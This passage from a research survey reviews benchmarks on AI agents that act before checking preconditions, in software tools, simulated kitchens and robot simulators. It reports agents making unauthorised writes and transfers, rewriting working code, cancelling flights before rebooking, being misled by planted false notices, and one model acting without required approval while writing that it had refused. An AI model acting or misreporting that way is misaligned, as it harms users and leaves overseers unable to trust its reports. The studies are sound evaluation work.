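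In 22 of the cases, the researchers also altered a record so that a precondition became false. This reduced action by 55 to 70 points, a much larger drop than removing a record produced, but the two ranges come from different sets of cases. On identical cases in the Inspect harness, DeepSeek acted in 5 of 20 with either change, and GLM acted in 5 of 22 with one and 6 of 22 with the other. It is therefore unclear whether agents respond better to a false precondition than to an unknown one.

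Even when agents were given the relevant tool results, they still acted prematurely in 30 to 42% of cases, so poor searching can explain only some of the premature actions. Supplying the results led to a statistically clear improvement only for Qwen. The warning to treat missing evidence as a risk had no clear effect on any agent, so agents probably need more than a reminder. Urgency had no clear effect either, but with only 43 cases, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect of the warning or of urgency.

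The most surprising result was that all three agents acted much less often when the requester vouched for the missing record. This rules out simple deference to people as the explanation for these cases, because deference would have made the agents act more often. The claim may have seemed suspicious because it conflicted with what the tools returned. Or it may just have drawn attention to the missing record, which the general warning did not do. Testing a neutral note that the record was missing would help distinguish these explanations.

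Fewer actions do not always mean more correct refusals, because runs with an invalid final answer are also counted as having no action. The experiment also left out GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, which had the highest overall score in the main test.

### Unread and unused information

*ACCORD* (Jiang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) examines failed runs by GPT-5 mini in two simulated environments. In AppWorld, agents use everyday applications such as email and shopping, and in ALFWorld they do household tasks by typing commands. The study sorts a sample of 30 failures from each environment by main cause. In an "incomplete" failure, the agent changed something without first getting the information it needed, while in an "overlooked" failure it had the information but acted against it.

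| Main cause | AppWorld | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete | 11 | 8 |
| Overlooked | 10 | 20 |
| Other | 9 | 2 |

Agents often assumed what a document contained. They would find the right note, then write code for a format they had guessed without reading it. They also stopped exploring too soon. One agent, which had to delete a payment card from all the user's applications, deleted it from one and never looked at the others.

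Claude Opus 4.6 labelled the AppWorld runs after reading each one along with a report of what had gone wrong. A script labelled the ALFWorld runs, and its "overlooked" category is less convincing. It includes any run in which the agent saw the target object but never picked it up, or picked it up but did not clean it as the task required. An agent that just ran out of steps could get the same label. The figure of 20 in 30 is therefore better evidence of where runs stalled than of whether agents ignored what they had seen.

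Jiang and colleagues' remedy, also called ACCORD, is more informative about causes. Before each change in AppWorld, a second agent reviews the history, makes its own read-only calls to fill any gaps, and approves or rejects the change. If it rejects the change, it points the main agent to the evidence it should look at. The main agent also gets two added instructions: to explore before acting, and to inspect content rather than guess at it. These are the shares of AppWorld tasks that GPT-5 mini completed:

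| Method | Normal tasks | Harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Basic agent | 63.7% | 42.0% |
| Self-critique before each change | 60.1% | 40.1% |
| Both added instructions, no second agent | 72.0% | 60.4% |
| Full ACCORD | 78.0% | 62.6% |

On the harder tasks, the two instructions alone produced 18 of the 21 points of improvement, so the agent was evidently already able to read more. The instruction to inspect content helped on its own, but the instruction to explore at the start did not, so it matters whether the agent reads what its next change depends on. Self-critique added no new facts and slightly reduced success. This fits the earlier result with planning agents, where a critic that could not query the state made no difference.

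In ALFWorld, the second agent writes a short report of the current state before each action, drawn mostly from what the main agent has already seen. It does not approve or reject anything. GPT-5 mini solved 85 of 109 tasks with these reports and 77 without them. A larger open model, Qwen3.5-27B, also solved eight more with the reports. These experiments modestly support the idea that agents lose track of the state, although the reports could include some new observations.

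Agents also leave evidence unused in longer runs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examines 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of them, evidence contradicting the error appeared before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. The paper also describes an agent that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply.

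Claude labelled the runs in this study knowing that every one had failed, and contradictions are easier to spot in hindsight. Nearly all the runs were attempts to answer questions, so the 72% may not apply to tasks where agents mostly change things. *LiveGeo* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with maps and places, describes a similar gap between having information and using it as a condition on a decision. In its example cases, some agents acknowledged a change in the world and still submitted an answer incompatible with it.

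### Trusting outdated information

An agent can also look something up and trust a source that is out of date or wrong. Sheng, Wang and Zhou (2026) built a benchmark, EnvTrustBench, to test this in *When Agents Overtrust Environmental Evidence*. In one example, a user asks an agent to upload a payment report to an address. The agent then finds a false notice saying that the address is no longer in use and that it should use another. The original address still works, and the agent could check this, but it sends the report to the new one.

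*Evaluating LLM Agents' Evidence-Grounding Robustness at Scale* tests agents on EnvTrustBench, a set of 55 cases that each contain a misleading claim and a way to check it. Agents followed the claim to the wrong result in 3,206 of 3,850 runs (83%), with rates from 55% to 97% across 14 pairings of model and harness. These rates do not measure how often agents make such errors in ordinary work, because every case includes a misleading claim and the researchers used feedback from earlier cases to refine later ones. The overall rate also combines cases of outdated information with cases of deliberate deception, which may affect agents differently.

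*Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) better isolates the effect of outdated information. Programming projects often include a file of instructions for agents, which can fall out of date as the code changes. When the file and the code disagreed, Claude Code and Codex CLI made choices that matched the code only about 4% of the time. Adding one sentence raised this to 91%. Without the sentence, Codex CLI rewrote working code to match the outdated file in 20 of 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20. It never rewrote working code this way when the sentence was included.

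Following an instruction file can be reasonable, so some of these errors reflect obedience more than carelessness. One sentence also had a large effect here, while the warning on SafeActBench had a weak one, possibly because the agents here only needed to know which of two sources to follow. On SafeActBench, the warned agents still had to work out which evidence was missing and what to do about it.

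### Favouring the request

Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Just Do It!?*, define "blind goal-directedness" as a tendency to pursue the user's goal regardless of whether it is feasible, safe or sensible in context. They tested nine models on BLIND-ACT, a set of 90 tasks on a simulated desktop computer. A language model judged whether each agent showed an intention to take an undesirable action and whether it completed that action.

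| Type of task | Showed the intention | Carried it out |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless request that becomes harmful in context | 81.1% | 52.5% |
| Ambiguous request that invites assumptions | 74.0% | 42.6% |
| Contradictory or impossible request | 87.4% | 28.9% |
| All tasks | 80.8% | 41.3% |

The ambiguous requests come closest to precondition blindness. In one, the user asked the agent to run a script that tidies a folder, but the folder contained two scripts. Agents often chose one by its name and ran it without reading it, and it deleted all the files.

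The overall rate of intention ranged from 63% for Claude Opus 4 to 96% for DeepSeek-R1. Telling the agents to pause and reflect before each step reduced the average to 61% and Claude Opus 4's rate to 21%. The researchers refined the tasks on several agents to bring out this behaviour, so the rates are higher than ordinary use would produce. The models are also from 2025 or earlier.

From reading the runs, Shayegani and colleagues describe three patterns of failure. These are qualitative observations, so the rates above do not show how common each pattern is:

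- Execution-first bias: the agent thinks about how to act and not about whether it should. While copying a violent threat into a comment, GPT-4.1 reasoned only about where to click and which keyboard shortcuts to use.
- Thought–action disconnect: the agent's action goes against its own reasoning. For example, o4-mini wrote that a file permission setting was insecure, named a safer one, and then applied the insecure one.
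- Request-primacy: the agent recognises a problem but proceeds because the user asked. Claude Sonnet 4 noted that a 20,000 GB partition was unrealistic on a 54 GB disk, and then tried to create it "as requested".

A model's written reasoning is not a reliable record of what produced its action. An agent that writes "the user asked for this" may have acted for that reason, or it may have given a plausible justification for something it would have done anyway. All the behavioural experiments here are also limited in this way, because they show which changes to a task alter what an agent does, but not what the model relied on internally.

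In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) more directly tested the preference for acting. They gave coding agents 200 real reports of bugs that were no longer in the code. The right response was to leave the working code alone, although agents could add tests or comments. Agents made unnecessary changes in 35 to 65% of cases, depending on the model and harness.

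The researchers then varied the instructions. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, they also had another model label what the agent did in each run:

| Instructions | Sonnet 4.6: tried to reproduce the bug before editing | Sonnet 4.6: noticed it was already fixed | Sonnet 4.6: left the code alone | GPT-5.4 mini: left the code alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug report only | 42.5% | 68.0% | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 70.0% | 79.5% | 65.5% | 47.5% |
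| Reproduce the bug, then fix it or report that it is gone | 81.5% | 81.0% | 80.5% | 88.5% |

Telling Sonnet 4.6 to reproduce the bug made it check more often and notice more often that the bug was gone, but did not reduce unnecessary changes. Those fell only when the instructions allowed it to change nothing. This is the best experimental evidence that agents can find out the relevant fact and still act against it because of how they understand the task. More reasoning did not clearly help. GPT-5.4 mini left the code alone in 62% of cases at its lowest reasoning setting and 66% at its highest, a difference well within the margin of error.

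A further test weakens the explanation that agents generally prefer to act. In 150 tasks, the code contained an earlier patch that had failed to fix the bug, so it still needed a change. Given only the bug report, Sonnet 4.6 left this broken code alone in 71% of cases, about as often as it left working code alone. An agent with a general bias towards action should have edited it more often. The agents may have assumed, without checking, that the existing patch had fixed the bug, which would be a different failure from a preference for acting.

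On these tasks, agents left broken code unchanged even more often when the instructions let them report that the bug was gone. The rate was 81% for Sonnet 4.6 and rose from 77% to 94% for GPT-5.4 mini. The option apparently made agents more willing to do nothing without making them better at recognizing when that was right.

### Does training cause it?

Gloaguen and colleagues suggest that the preference for acting comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts at tasks. Most coding tasks in this training require a change, so the model gets little practice at recognising when no change is needed. Jiang and colleagues suspect that agents' assumptions come from training on similar instructions. Both are conjectures, since neither study trained a model to test them.

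Training could plausibly teach a model to skip checks if the reward depends only on the final state. In that case, a lucky run that skips a check gets the same reward as a careful one and takes fewer calls, and over many attempts the model could learn to prefer skipping.

Such training might teach agents to prefer finishing quickly more than it teaches them to prefer acting. In SafeActBench's no-action cases, agents stopped investigating early far more often than they took a wrong action. Gloaguen and colleagues also found that agents made more unnecessary changes when checking took more work. Sonnet 4.6 left working code alone in 65% of cases when it had the project's history and a ready-made test environment, but in only 50% without them.

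A direct test would be to train two copies of a model on the same tasks, rewarding one only for the final state and the other also for confirming the preconditions. If the conjecture is right, the second copy should act prematurely less often than the first on new tasks, and leave necessary work undone no more often.

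## When does a skipped check cause damage that cannot be undone?

An agent that skips a check causes permanent damage only if the precondition is false, the environment accepts the action anyway, and nobody can reverse the effect. Requiring all three makes a permanent loss less likely, but an agent that acts often enough can still cause such losses regularly.

### From a skipped check to a permanent loss

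The example below uses invented figures for an agent that takes 200 consequential actions a week.

| Event | Share of the row above | Actions per week |
|---|---|---|
| The agent takes a consequential action | | 200 |
| It skips the check | 5% | 10 |
| The precondition is false | 10% | 1 |
| The tool accepts the action (it rejects the other 80%) | 20% | 0.2 |
| Nobody can reverse the effect | 50% | 0.1 |

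This agent causes about five permanent losses a year. Because the shares multiply, halving any of them halves the losses. A tool that rejects 90% of wrong actions instead of 80% lets half as many through, which prevents as many losses as halving the number of checks the agent skips.

With N actions a week, the expected number of losses L is

L = N · P(skip) · P(false | skip) · P(accept | skip, false) · P(irreversible | skip, false, accept).

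The product is exact if each probability describes the actions that got through all the earlier steps. Operators will rarely have such figures. More often, they will take one number from the agent's logs and another from a list of its tools, and multiplying these assumes that the steps are independent. Suppose the 50% in the last row is the share of the agent's tools with irreversible effects. If developers wrote checks for edits to records but none for deletions and outgoing messages, nearly all the wrong actions that get through will be irreversible, and the agent will cause a loss every five weeks instead of every ten. If the agent takes more care before irreversible actions, losses will be rarer than calculated.

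Errors can also depend on each other. If the losses in the example are independent, the agent has less than a 1% chance of getting through a year without one. But if one mistaken belief leads to a series of wrong calls, so that losses come in batches of ten, that chance rises to about 59%, even though the average number of losses stays the same. A year without a loss would then be weak evidence that the agent is safe.

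The calculation leaves out actions that the agent checked and still got wrong. If the agent got 1% of the other 190 actions wrong, that would add 1.9 wrong actions a week, almost twice as many as the skipped checks cause.

Some evidence suggests that agents make more errors in situations where errors are harder to undo. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested each of 11 models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, using a program to compare every successful write with what the user had authorised. At least one unauthorised write went through in 15.2% of runs. The rate was 9% when the item to change stood alone, but 21 to 22% when it belonged to a series or thread, or had related records in another application. Errors in these linked tasks were also harder to take back, because more than half of the runs with an unauthorised write affected someone outside the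 workspace, compared with about a fifth when the item stood alone. The researchers planted traps in every task, so the rates do not carry over to ordinary office work.

*No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026) found that damage is also uneven across tasks. Nine models repeatedly attempted 20 customer-service and IT tasks, most of them designed to make damage fairly likely, and a program compared the database before and after each run. Claude Opus 4.6 did damage on only one of the 20 tasks, in 5 of 32 runs, so a single test run of that task would miss the problem 84% of the time. A single run could also contain many errors. In one, a small Mistral model reassigned 189 cases unrelated to its task.

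### When the environment accepts the error

A small detail in a tool's interface can determine whether the tool rejects a wrong action. A coding agent can describe an edit by position, such as "replace lines 40 to 52", or it can quote the text to replace. Both kinds of edit depend on the relevant part of the file being unchanged since the agent read it.

Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, prepared 640 edits to 224 Python files, then changed the files' indentation or shifted their lines before applying the edits. After a shift of one line, edits by line number corrupted 99.1% of files without an error message. Edits that quoted the exact text never landed in the wrong place, because they failed with an error when the text did not match. However, exact matching completed only 17.6% of edits across the various changes to the files. The study did not use a language model, so the figures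 show how an interface handles an outdated edit, not how often agents produce one.

Corrupted code is usually recoverable if the project keeps earlier versions. An error that the environment accepts can still become permanent, because nobody has a reason to start repairing it and the means of repair may disappear in the meantime.

### Latent failures in a simulated kitchen

*SIMMER* (Lu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) introduces a benchmark to measure failures of this kind. Its simulated kitchen has 77 actions and 262 objects, drawn from online recipes. Each action has preconditions and effects, and each object has properties that can change, such as being raw, dirty or contaminated. A language model receives these definitions and a cooking task, then writes a complete plan. The 100 tasks average about 27 actions each.

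A program then simulates the plan step by step. If an action's precondition is false, as when the agent tries to pick up an egg while holding a bowl, the program records an immediate failure and continues. After the last step, it checks for latent failures, such as contaminated or undercooked food, unwashed ingredients, or a stove that is still on. In the main example, every step succeeds, but the salad is unsafe because the agent slices raw chicken on a cutting board, cooks the chicken, and then cuts the salad vegetables on the same unwashed board.

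The results for the six models, with failures counted across all 100 plans, are:

| Model | Plans without any failure | Plans with a latent failure | Immediate failures | Latent failures | Irreversible latent failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17 | 32 | 197 | 50 | 24 |
| GPT-5.4 | 13 | 56 | 175 | 111 | 55 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 | 29 | 264 | 106 | 103 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1 | 48 | 488 | 166 | 146 |
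| Qwen 3.5 27B | 1 | 46 | 442 | 173 | 146 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 | 52 | 544 | 109 | 94 |

No model wrote more than 17 error-free plans. GPT-5.4 had the fewest immediate failures but the most plans with a latent failure. A low rate of rejected actions is therefore a poor guide to how many errors get through.

Lu and colleagues conclude that most latent failures are irreversible. Across the six models combined, 79% were. The share was more than half for four of the models but just under half for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Claude Opus 4.6 had the fewest plans with a latent failure, but 97% of its latent failures were irreversible.

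The label "irreversible" is also debatable. Lu and colleagues apply it to contamination because no later action removes the bacteria from the vegetables. But the program counts contaminated food as a failure only if the agent serves it without cooking it afterwards, so the agent can often still prevent the harm. Until somebody eats the salad, the agent could also throw the vegetables away and cut new ones, which would make the failure compensable.

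Most of these models ran with little or no reasoning, and the earlier comparison of GPT-4.1 with GPT-5 showed that reasoning matters a great deal for planning. The rates for the best current models are therefore probably lower. The difference between the two kinds of failure may persist as models improve, because it depends on what an agent can learn from its environment.

### Why feedback can make things worse

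An agent that sees the result of each step should make fewer mistakes than one that writes its whole plan in advance. Lu and colleagues tested this with GPT-5.4, using two methods that return the updated state after every step, ReAct and Inner Monologue. They also tested a prompting method of their own, "counterfactual foresight", which uses no feedback. The table gives failures per plan:

| Method | Feedback | Immediate | Latent | Irreversible | Plans without any failure |
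|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | no | 1.75 | 1.11 | 0.55 | 13% |
| ReAct | yes | 0.06 | 1.98 | 0.76 | 10% |
| Inner Monologue | yes | 0.28 | 1.91 | 0.81 | 15% |
| Foresight, state tracking only | no | 0.69 | 1.13 | 0.48 | not reported |
| Foresight, safety checks only | no | 1.57 | 0.55 | 0.32 | not reported |
| Full foresight | no | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 54% |

ReAct almost eliminated immediate failures, but latent failures rose by 78%. Total failures still fell from 2.86 to 2.04 per plan, even though fewer plans were free of error. An operator who watched only the error messages would think the agent almost never failed.

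The simulator reports when a precondition is false, but not when a cutting board has contaminated the salad. Feedback therefore helps the agent correct only the errors that the simulator rejects. Lu and colleagues add that corrections require extra steps, each of which is another opportunity for a latent failure. This is plausible, but they did not test it separately, for example by comparing latent failures per step. Another possible explanation is that agents that decide one step at a time plan less for how the meal will turn out.

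Foresight prompting tells the model to simulate each step before committing to it. The model must track the state, such as what it is holding and which containers are open, and check for hazards, such as raw meat and vegetables sharing a board. State tracking alone cut immediate failures by 61% but did not reduce latent ones. Safety checks alone halved latent failures but cut immediate ones by only 10%. A model can track that the board touched raw chicken and still not check whether the salad will be contaminated.

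Two features of the experiment inflate the apparent benefit of foresight. The foresight prompt names several of the hazards that the program later looks for, including shared cutting boards and undercooked eggs, so it partly gives away the answers. GPT-5.4 also ran at low reasoning effort with the basic prompt but at high effort with foresight, and Claude Opus 4.6 used extended reasoning only with foresight.

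For the other models, the gains were smaller or less consistent. Foresight cut Claude Opus 4.6's irreversible failures by 75%. But the number of plans with at least one irreversible failure barely changed for Gemini 3 Flash (20 to 21), Llama 3.3 70B (45 to 43) and Qwen 3.5 27B (34 to 37).

A second pass over the finished plan with a checklist of typical errors also helped the stronger models. GPT-5.4's latent failures fell from 1.11 to 0.40 per plan, and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 1.06 to 0.26. Self-criticism did not help in the earlier experiments with planning agents and AppWorld, probably because the critic had no new information. Here the checklist pointed to specific hazards. But Gemini 3 Flash did worse with the checklist, and its latent failures rose from 0.50 to 0.74 per plan.

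### Is a latent failure an unwritten precondition?

Many latent failures look like violations of an unwritten precondition. If the simulator's rule for cutting vegetables required a clean board, the unsafe step would fail at once, and the agent could wash the board and try again. The failure would have the same structure as the unverified drop in the database example.

The stove is harder to fit into this account. An agent that leaves it on has left out an action rather than taken one too early, and the missing condition belongs to the goal. A designer could make "all appliances are off" a precondition of serving the meal, but this only works because every plan in SIMMER must end with serving. A cake without baking powder fits even less well, because the agent can still bake it, but the result is not the cake the user wanted.

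Some rules also depend on what the agent will do next. Cutting vegetables on a contaminated board does no harm if they will be cooked in a soup, but it ruins them for a salad. A precondition refers only to the present state, so always requiring a clean board would forbid some safe plans. Applying the rule at serving instead would allow those plans and still prevent illness, but the agent would discover the problem too late to save the salad vegetables.

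Lu and colleagues identify three causes of latent failure, and only one is ignorance of an implicit precondition, such as the need to wash a dirty eggshell before cracking the egg. The most common cause is losing track of how contamination spreads, and the third is neglecting to clean up once the meal is ready. The first two can be hard to tell apart. When two annotators sorted the failures independently, most of their disagreements were over which of those two causes applied.

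Even where a rule would work, somebody has to think of it. The list of conditions that must hold for an everyday action to be safe has no obvious end. Researchers in artificial intelligence call this the qualification problem, and SIMMER has it too. It detects a latent failure only if its designers anticipated it, so a plan that goes wrong in some other way counts as a success.

### Acting first and declining afterwards

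Some agents recognise that they should not act, but only after acting. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software environments. In one task of each pair, the agent should do what the user asks. In the other, a single detail is different, such as a missing parameter, a contradiction in the request, a broken tool, or a "do not delete" label on a file, and the agent should decline or ask a question. An agent passes a pair only if it gets both tasks right, so an agent that always acts or always declines scores zero.

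The best of the 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 59.4%. On average, models got 81% of the tasks right where they should act and 59% right where they should not. Each model attempted each task once, so differences of a few points mean little.

In 115 of the runs where the agent should have declined (2.6%), it took a state-changing action and then gave an answer that the judge, another language model, classified as declining. Of these 115 runs, 98 were on tasks that asked the agent to change something, about 4% of the runs on such tasks. The rate was much higher for GPT-5.1 (10.1%) and GPT-5.2 (8.6%). Agents more often went ahead without objecting, which they did in 19.7% of all the runs where they should have declined.

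Liu and colleagues describe the actions in these 115 runs as irreversible, but their program checks only whether the agent changed the state, not whether anyone could change it back. So the figures are best read as upper limits on how often agents did something irreversible and then declined.

In one task, a user asks the agent to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next departure. Seven models cancelled the flight before pointing out that the requirements for the new booking contradicted each other, which left the user without either flight. As in the database example, the agent gave up the original before confirming that it had a replacement. It may have reported the failed rebooking honestly, but only after the original flight had been cancelled.

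Other agents had the relevant warning before they acted. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 acknowledged that the tool for verifying a payment was missing and then transferred $500 without authorisation. In tasks where the problem emerged only during the work, 74% of failures happened after a tool had returned the decisive information. Three models, including GPT-5.1, tried to transfer $5,000,000. The transfer was wrong for a different reason, but it failed because the tool required a sufficient balance and the simulated account did not hold enough money.

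Agents were not noticeably more careful when a task called for a change, even though the stakes were higher. They correctly held back in 58.5% of these tasks, compared with 61.8% of tasks that called only for information. This comparison does not separate reversible from irreversible changes.

Khurdi found a more troubling version of acting and then declining. In one task, a change to a company's IT systems required approval from an advisory board. In 12 of 16 runs, Llama 3.3 70B went ahead without approval and also wrote that it had refused. Anyone who read only its final message would have recorded 12 safe refusals. This behavior seems to be specific to certain models. DeepSeek V3.2 did it once in 32 runs, and Claude Opus 4.6 and gpt-oss-120b never did.

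The same task shows that damage can be permanent even when the data is easy to restore. Khurdi distinguishes actions that the tools cannot reverse, such as deleting a record or sending a notification, from actions that bypass a required authorisation. An administrator can reset the changed field in seconds, but the change will still have been made without approval. Whether this counts as irreversible depends on why the approval was required. If the board's purpose was to prevent an outage and there was no outage, resetting the field restores nearly everything. But a later review cannot fix the problem if the company has to show an auditor that the board reviewed every change in advance.

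### Errors at state-changing steps

Only a small share of an agent's steps can do direct damage. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) examined runs on the airline and retail tasks of τ-Bench, the predecessor of τ²-Bench, where state-changing calls made up 14 to 18% of all steps. They measured how much the number of state-changing calls in each run differed from the number in a correct run, and did the same for read-only calls. They then used logistic regression to estimate how each difference affected the odds of success.

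| Model | Tasks | Odds multiplier per state-changing departure | Odds multiplier per read-only departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Retail | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| GPT-5 | Airline | 0.13 | 0.96 |
| Qwen3-Thinking | Retail | 0.45 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3-Thinking | Airline | 0.09 | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Retail | 0.08 | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Airline | 0.04 | 0.81 |

Suppose GPT-5 would otherwise have a 75% chance of completing an airline task. One missing or extra state-changing call reduces that chance to about 28%, while one missing or extra lookup reduces it only to about 74%.

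Part of this contrast comes from τ-Bench's scoring, which compares the final database with the correct one. An extra write usually changes the database, while an extra lookup cannot. The regression also does not distinguish a harmless, reversible write from a permanent one.

The regression understates the harm of a missing lookup because it holds the number of state-changing calls constant, and a skipped check does its harm mainly by leading to a wrong write. If an agent fails to look up the fare rules and then cancels a ticket it should have left alone, the regression attributes the failure to the cancellation.

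The result does support placing safeguards at the few steps that change something. Just before such a step, Cuadron and colleagues' system, SABER, reminds the agent of the relevant rules, and it describes the call in plain words and asks the user to confirm it. It also summarises older parts of the conversation so that outdated details do not mislead the agent. On a corrected version of the airline tasks, Qwen3-Thinking's success rate rose from 58% to 68% with the reminder, 69% with confirmation and 79% with both. On the retail tasks, either one alone raised it from 67% to about 81%, but the two together raised it only to 78%.

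Stronger models gained less. On the corrected tasks, GPT-5 improved from 79% to 82% for the airline and from 81% to 83% for retail, while Claude Sonnet 4 got slightly worse on retail. Another language model played the user who confirmed each call. It had a description of what the customer wanted and did not tire of repeated requests, so these results may overstate how well confirmation works with real people.

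## Do robots directed by language models make the same errors?

Robots directed by language models also skip checks and do things in the wrong order, at least in simulation, where nearly all the tests are done. Researchers have good reason to use simulators, since testing whether a physical robot will start a fire means risking a fire. The physical world also lacks several of the protections that software agents have.

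### What changes in the physical world

A software agent can query a database for an exact value, but a robot has to work out from camera images whether a plate is clean or a pan is hot, and the images may not show it. Sometimes the robot has to act in order to check, such as by opening a cabinet to see the plate inside.

Physical actions are also continuous, unlike deleting a file. A gripper can press a bottle against a shelf with a range of forces, and an instruction such as "place the bottle on the shelf" doesn't specify the force, speed and tilt that determine whether the movement is safe.

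A robot's software may reject a target that the arm can't reach, but very little in a kitchen blocks a bad command. A stove, for example, heats whatever is on it. In the notation of the first section, the physical world's γ is almost always defined, so most safety preconditions are not enforced.

Many physical results also have no reverse plan. A robot can put a moved cup back, and the owner can replace a broken one, but nobody can undo a burn. The damage can also depend on where an accident happens, since a spill that wipes off a tiled floor can permanently damage a laptop.

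### Missing steps and late precautions

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Embodied Agent Interface*, sorted the errors in language models' plans for two household simulators, BEHAVIOR and VirtualHome. The models received the state of the scene as text, so they didn't have to perceive anything. A plan has a missing step if it leaves out something that a later action needs, such as opening a box before taking an object out of it. It can also have the right steps in the wrong order, or use an object in a way that the object doesn't allow. These are the results for 100 BEHAVIOR tasks, in percent:

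| Model | Missing step | Wrong order | Impossible use of an object | Plan could run to the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36 | 9 | 1 | 53 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25 | 5 | 1 | 69 |
| o1-preview | 6 | 0 | 2 | 91 |

Missing steps were by far the most common of these errors. The early reasoning model o1-preview made far fewer of them than the other models, which matches the progress of reasoning models on planning tasks. Its advantage was much smaller in VirtualHome, where 12% of its plans had a missing step, compared with 15% for GPT-4o.

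The simulator rejects all these errors. A missing precaution is harder to detect, because the robot can usually carry out the plan without it. *IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests for such omissions with 161 scenarios in simulated homes. In one, a robot has to put an apple on a plate, but finds when it opens the cabinet that the plate is stained. The final scene is the same whether the robot wipes the plate before or after putting the apple on it, so the benchmark checks for stains just before the apple goes on. In another task, which *EMBGuard* (2026) uses as an example, the robot should move a blender out of the sink before wiping the sink, because of the electrical risk.

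Other precautions are due after the risky step, such as turning off a stove. The program scores the two kinds separately. The models in this test were vision-language models, which take images as well as text. They chose one action at a time, and their prompt included a general reminder to consider safety. The last two columns count only precautions that the robot's own actions had made necessary:

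| Model | Tasks completed | Completed safely | Precautions taken before the risky step | Precautions taken after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.3% | 33.8% | 16.7% | 81.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.3% | 38.8% | 23.5% | 82.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.8% | 42.5% | 30.3% | 90.5% |

The models usually took precautions after a risky step but rarely before one. Lu and colleagues suggest that this is because a model's list of past actions records that it turned the stove on, while the stains on a plate appear only in the images. A written description of the initial scene improved early precautions more than late ones, which supports this explanation, but the description may also have revealed the hazards.

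When the prompt listed the exact safety conditions, GPT-4o took 94% of the early precautions and Gemini 2.5 Pro took all of them. Asking the models to identify hazards themselves before planning helped less. It raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of early precautions from 30% to 63% and GPT-4o's from 17% to 45%, but GPT-4o then completed only 54% of its tasks.

*SafeAgentBench* (Yin, Pang and colleagues, 2024), an older simulated benchmark, has 750 tasks, but only 50 are informative about skipped checks. These long tasks test whether the agent takes a precaution during a longer job, such as turning off a burner within two steps of turning it on, before going to water a plant. Another 400 test whether the agent refuses a dangerous request, and the remaining 300 are safe tasks for comparison. With GPT-4, the best of nine agent designs completed 70% of the long tasks safely and 11% unsafely. A ReAct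 agent was unsafe in only 8%, but mainly because it failed to finish 88% of them. The underlying model also matters. In *SafeMind* (2025), a design called LLM-Planner completed 42% of the long tasks safely with GPT-4o, compared with 14% for the same design with GPT-4 in the original study.

### Premature actions by newer models

The closest physical counterpart to a test of premature action comes from Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SafeRelBench*. It covers hazards that arise because one object is on, in or near another. For example, a robot that moves a box before removing the vase on top of it may drop the vase. Each such condition g belongs to a risky action R(g), and the condition must hold in the state just before that action:

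aₖ = R(g) ⇒ g holds in sₖ₋₁.

This has the same form as a precondition, but the simulator does not enforce it. The robot can move the box whether or not the condition is met, and a separate program records whether the move was safe.

Averaged over the three kinds of relation, the results were:

| Model | Tasks completed | Completed safely |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 73% | 40% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 39% |
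| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58% | 27% |

So 44 to 54% of the completed tasks were unsafe, even though the prompt included an instruction to pay special attention to safety. Some of these failures concern the final state rather than the order of steps, so the share of tasks with a premature action may be lower.

Yang and colleagues attribute the gap largely to spatial relations, because models did much better on most of the comparison tasks, which had other kinds of hazard. The comparison tasks for containers don't fit this explanation, because GPT-5.4 completed 86% of them but only 3% safely, compared with 34% safely on the container tasks with a spatial hazard. More detailed safety prompts made some models safer, but sometimes those models also finished fewer tasks.

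### Does better planning make robots safer?

*Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) measured planning ability separately from the ability to avoid danger. Its benchmark, DESPITE, describes each scene and each action's ordinary preconditions in a formal language, with no images and no robot. Some actions also have a hidden danger condition. For example, putting a knife on a table is dangerous if a child is near the table. The model can read that a child is there, but the prompt doesn't mark the combination as dangerous. A plan is feasible if it reaches the goal and safe if it also triggers no danger.

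Gemini 3 Pro failed to write a feasible plan for only 0.4% of the 1,044 hardest tasks, but about 28% of its plans were dangerous. 19% of GPT-5's feasible plans and 52% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's were dangerous. Zhang and colleagues chose these tasks because other models had found them difficult, so the rates overstate the danger in ordinary tasks. Some of the dangers are social rather than physical, such as interrupting a church service.

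To judge danger avoidance in plans that could not run, the researchers made each action's preconditions true by force and then checked whether the plan triggered a danger. If F is the share of feasible plans and I is the share that avoid danger under this procedure, the share S of plans that are both feasible and safe is approximately

S ≈ F · I.

Improving F can increase safety until nearly every plan is feasible, after which only improving I can. Reasoning raised DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's F from about 52% to 99%, but raised its I only from 46% to 57%. Model size also affected F more than I. Between the smallest and largest Llama models tested, F rose from 0.5% to 52.5%, while I rose from 41% to 52%.

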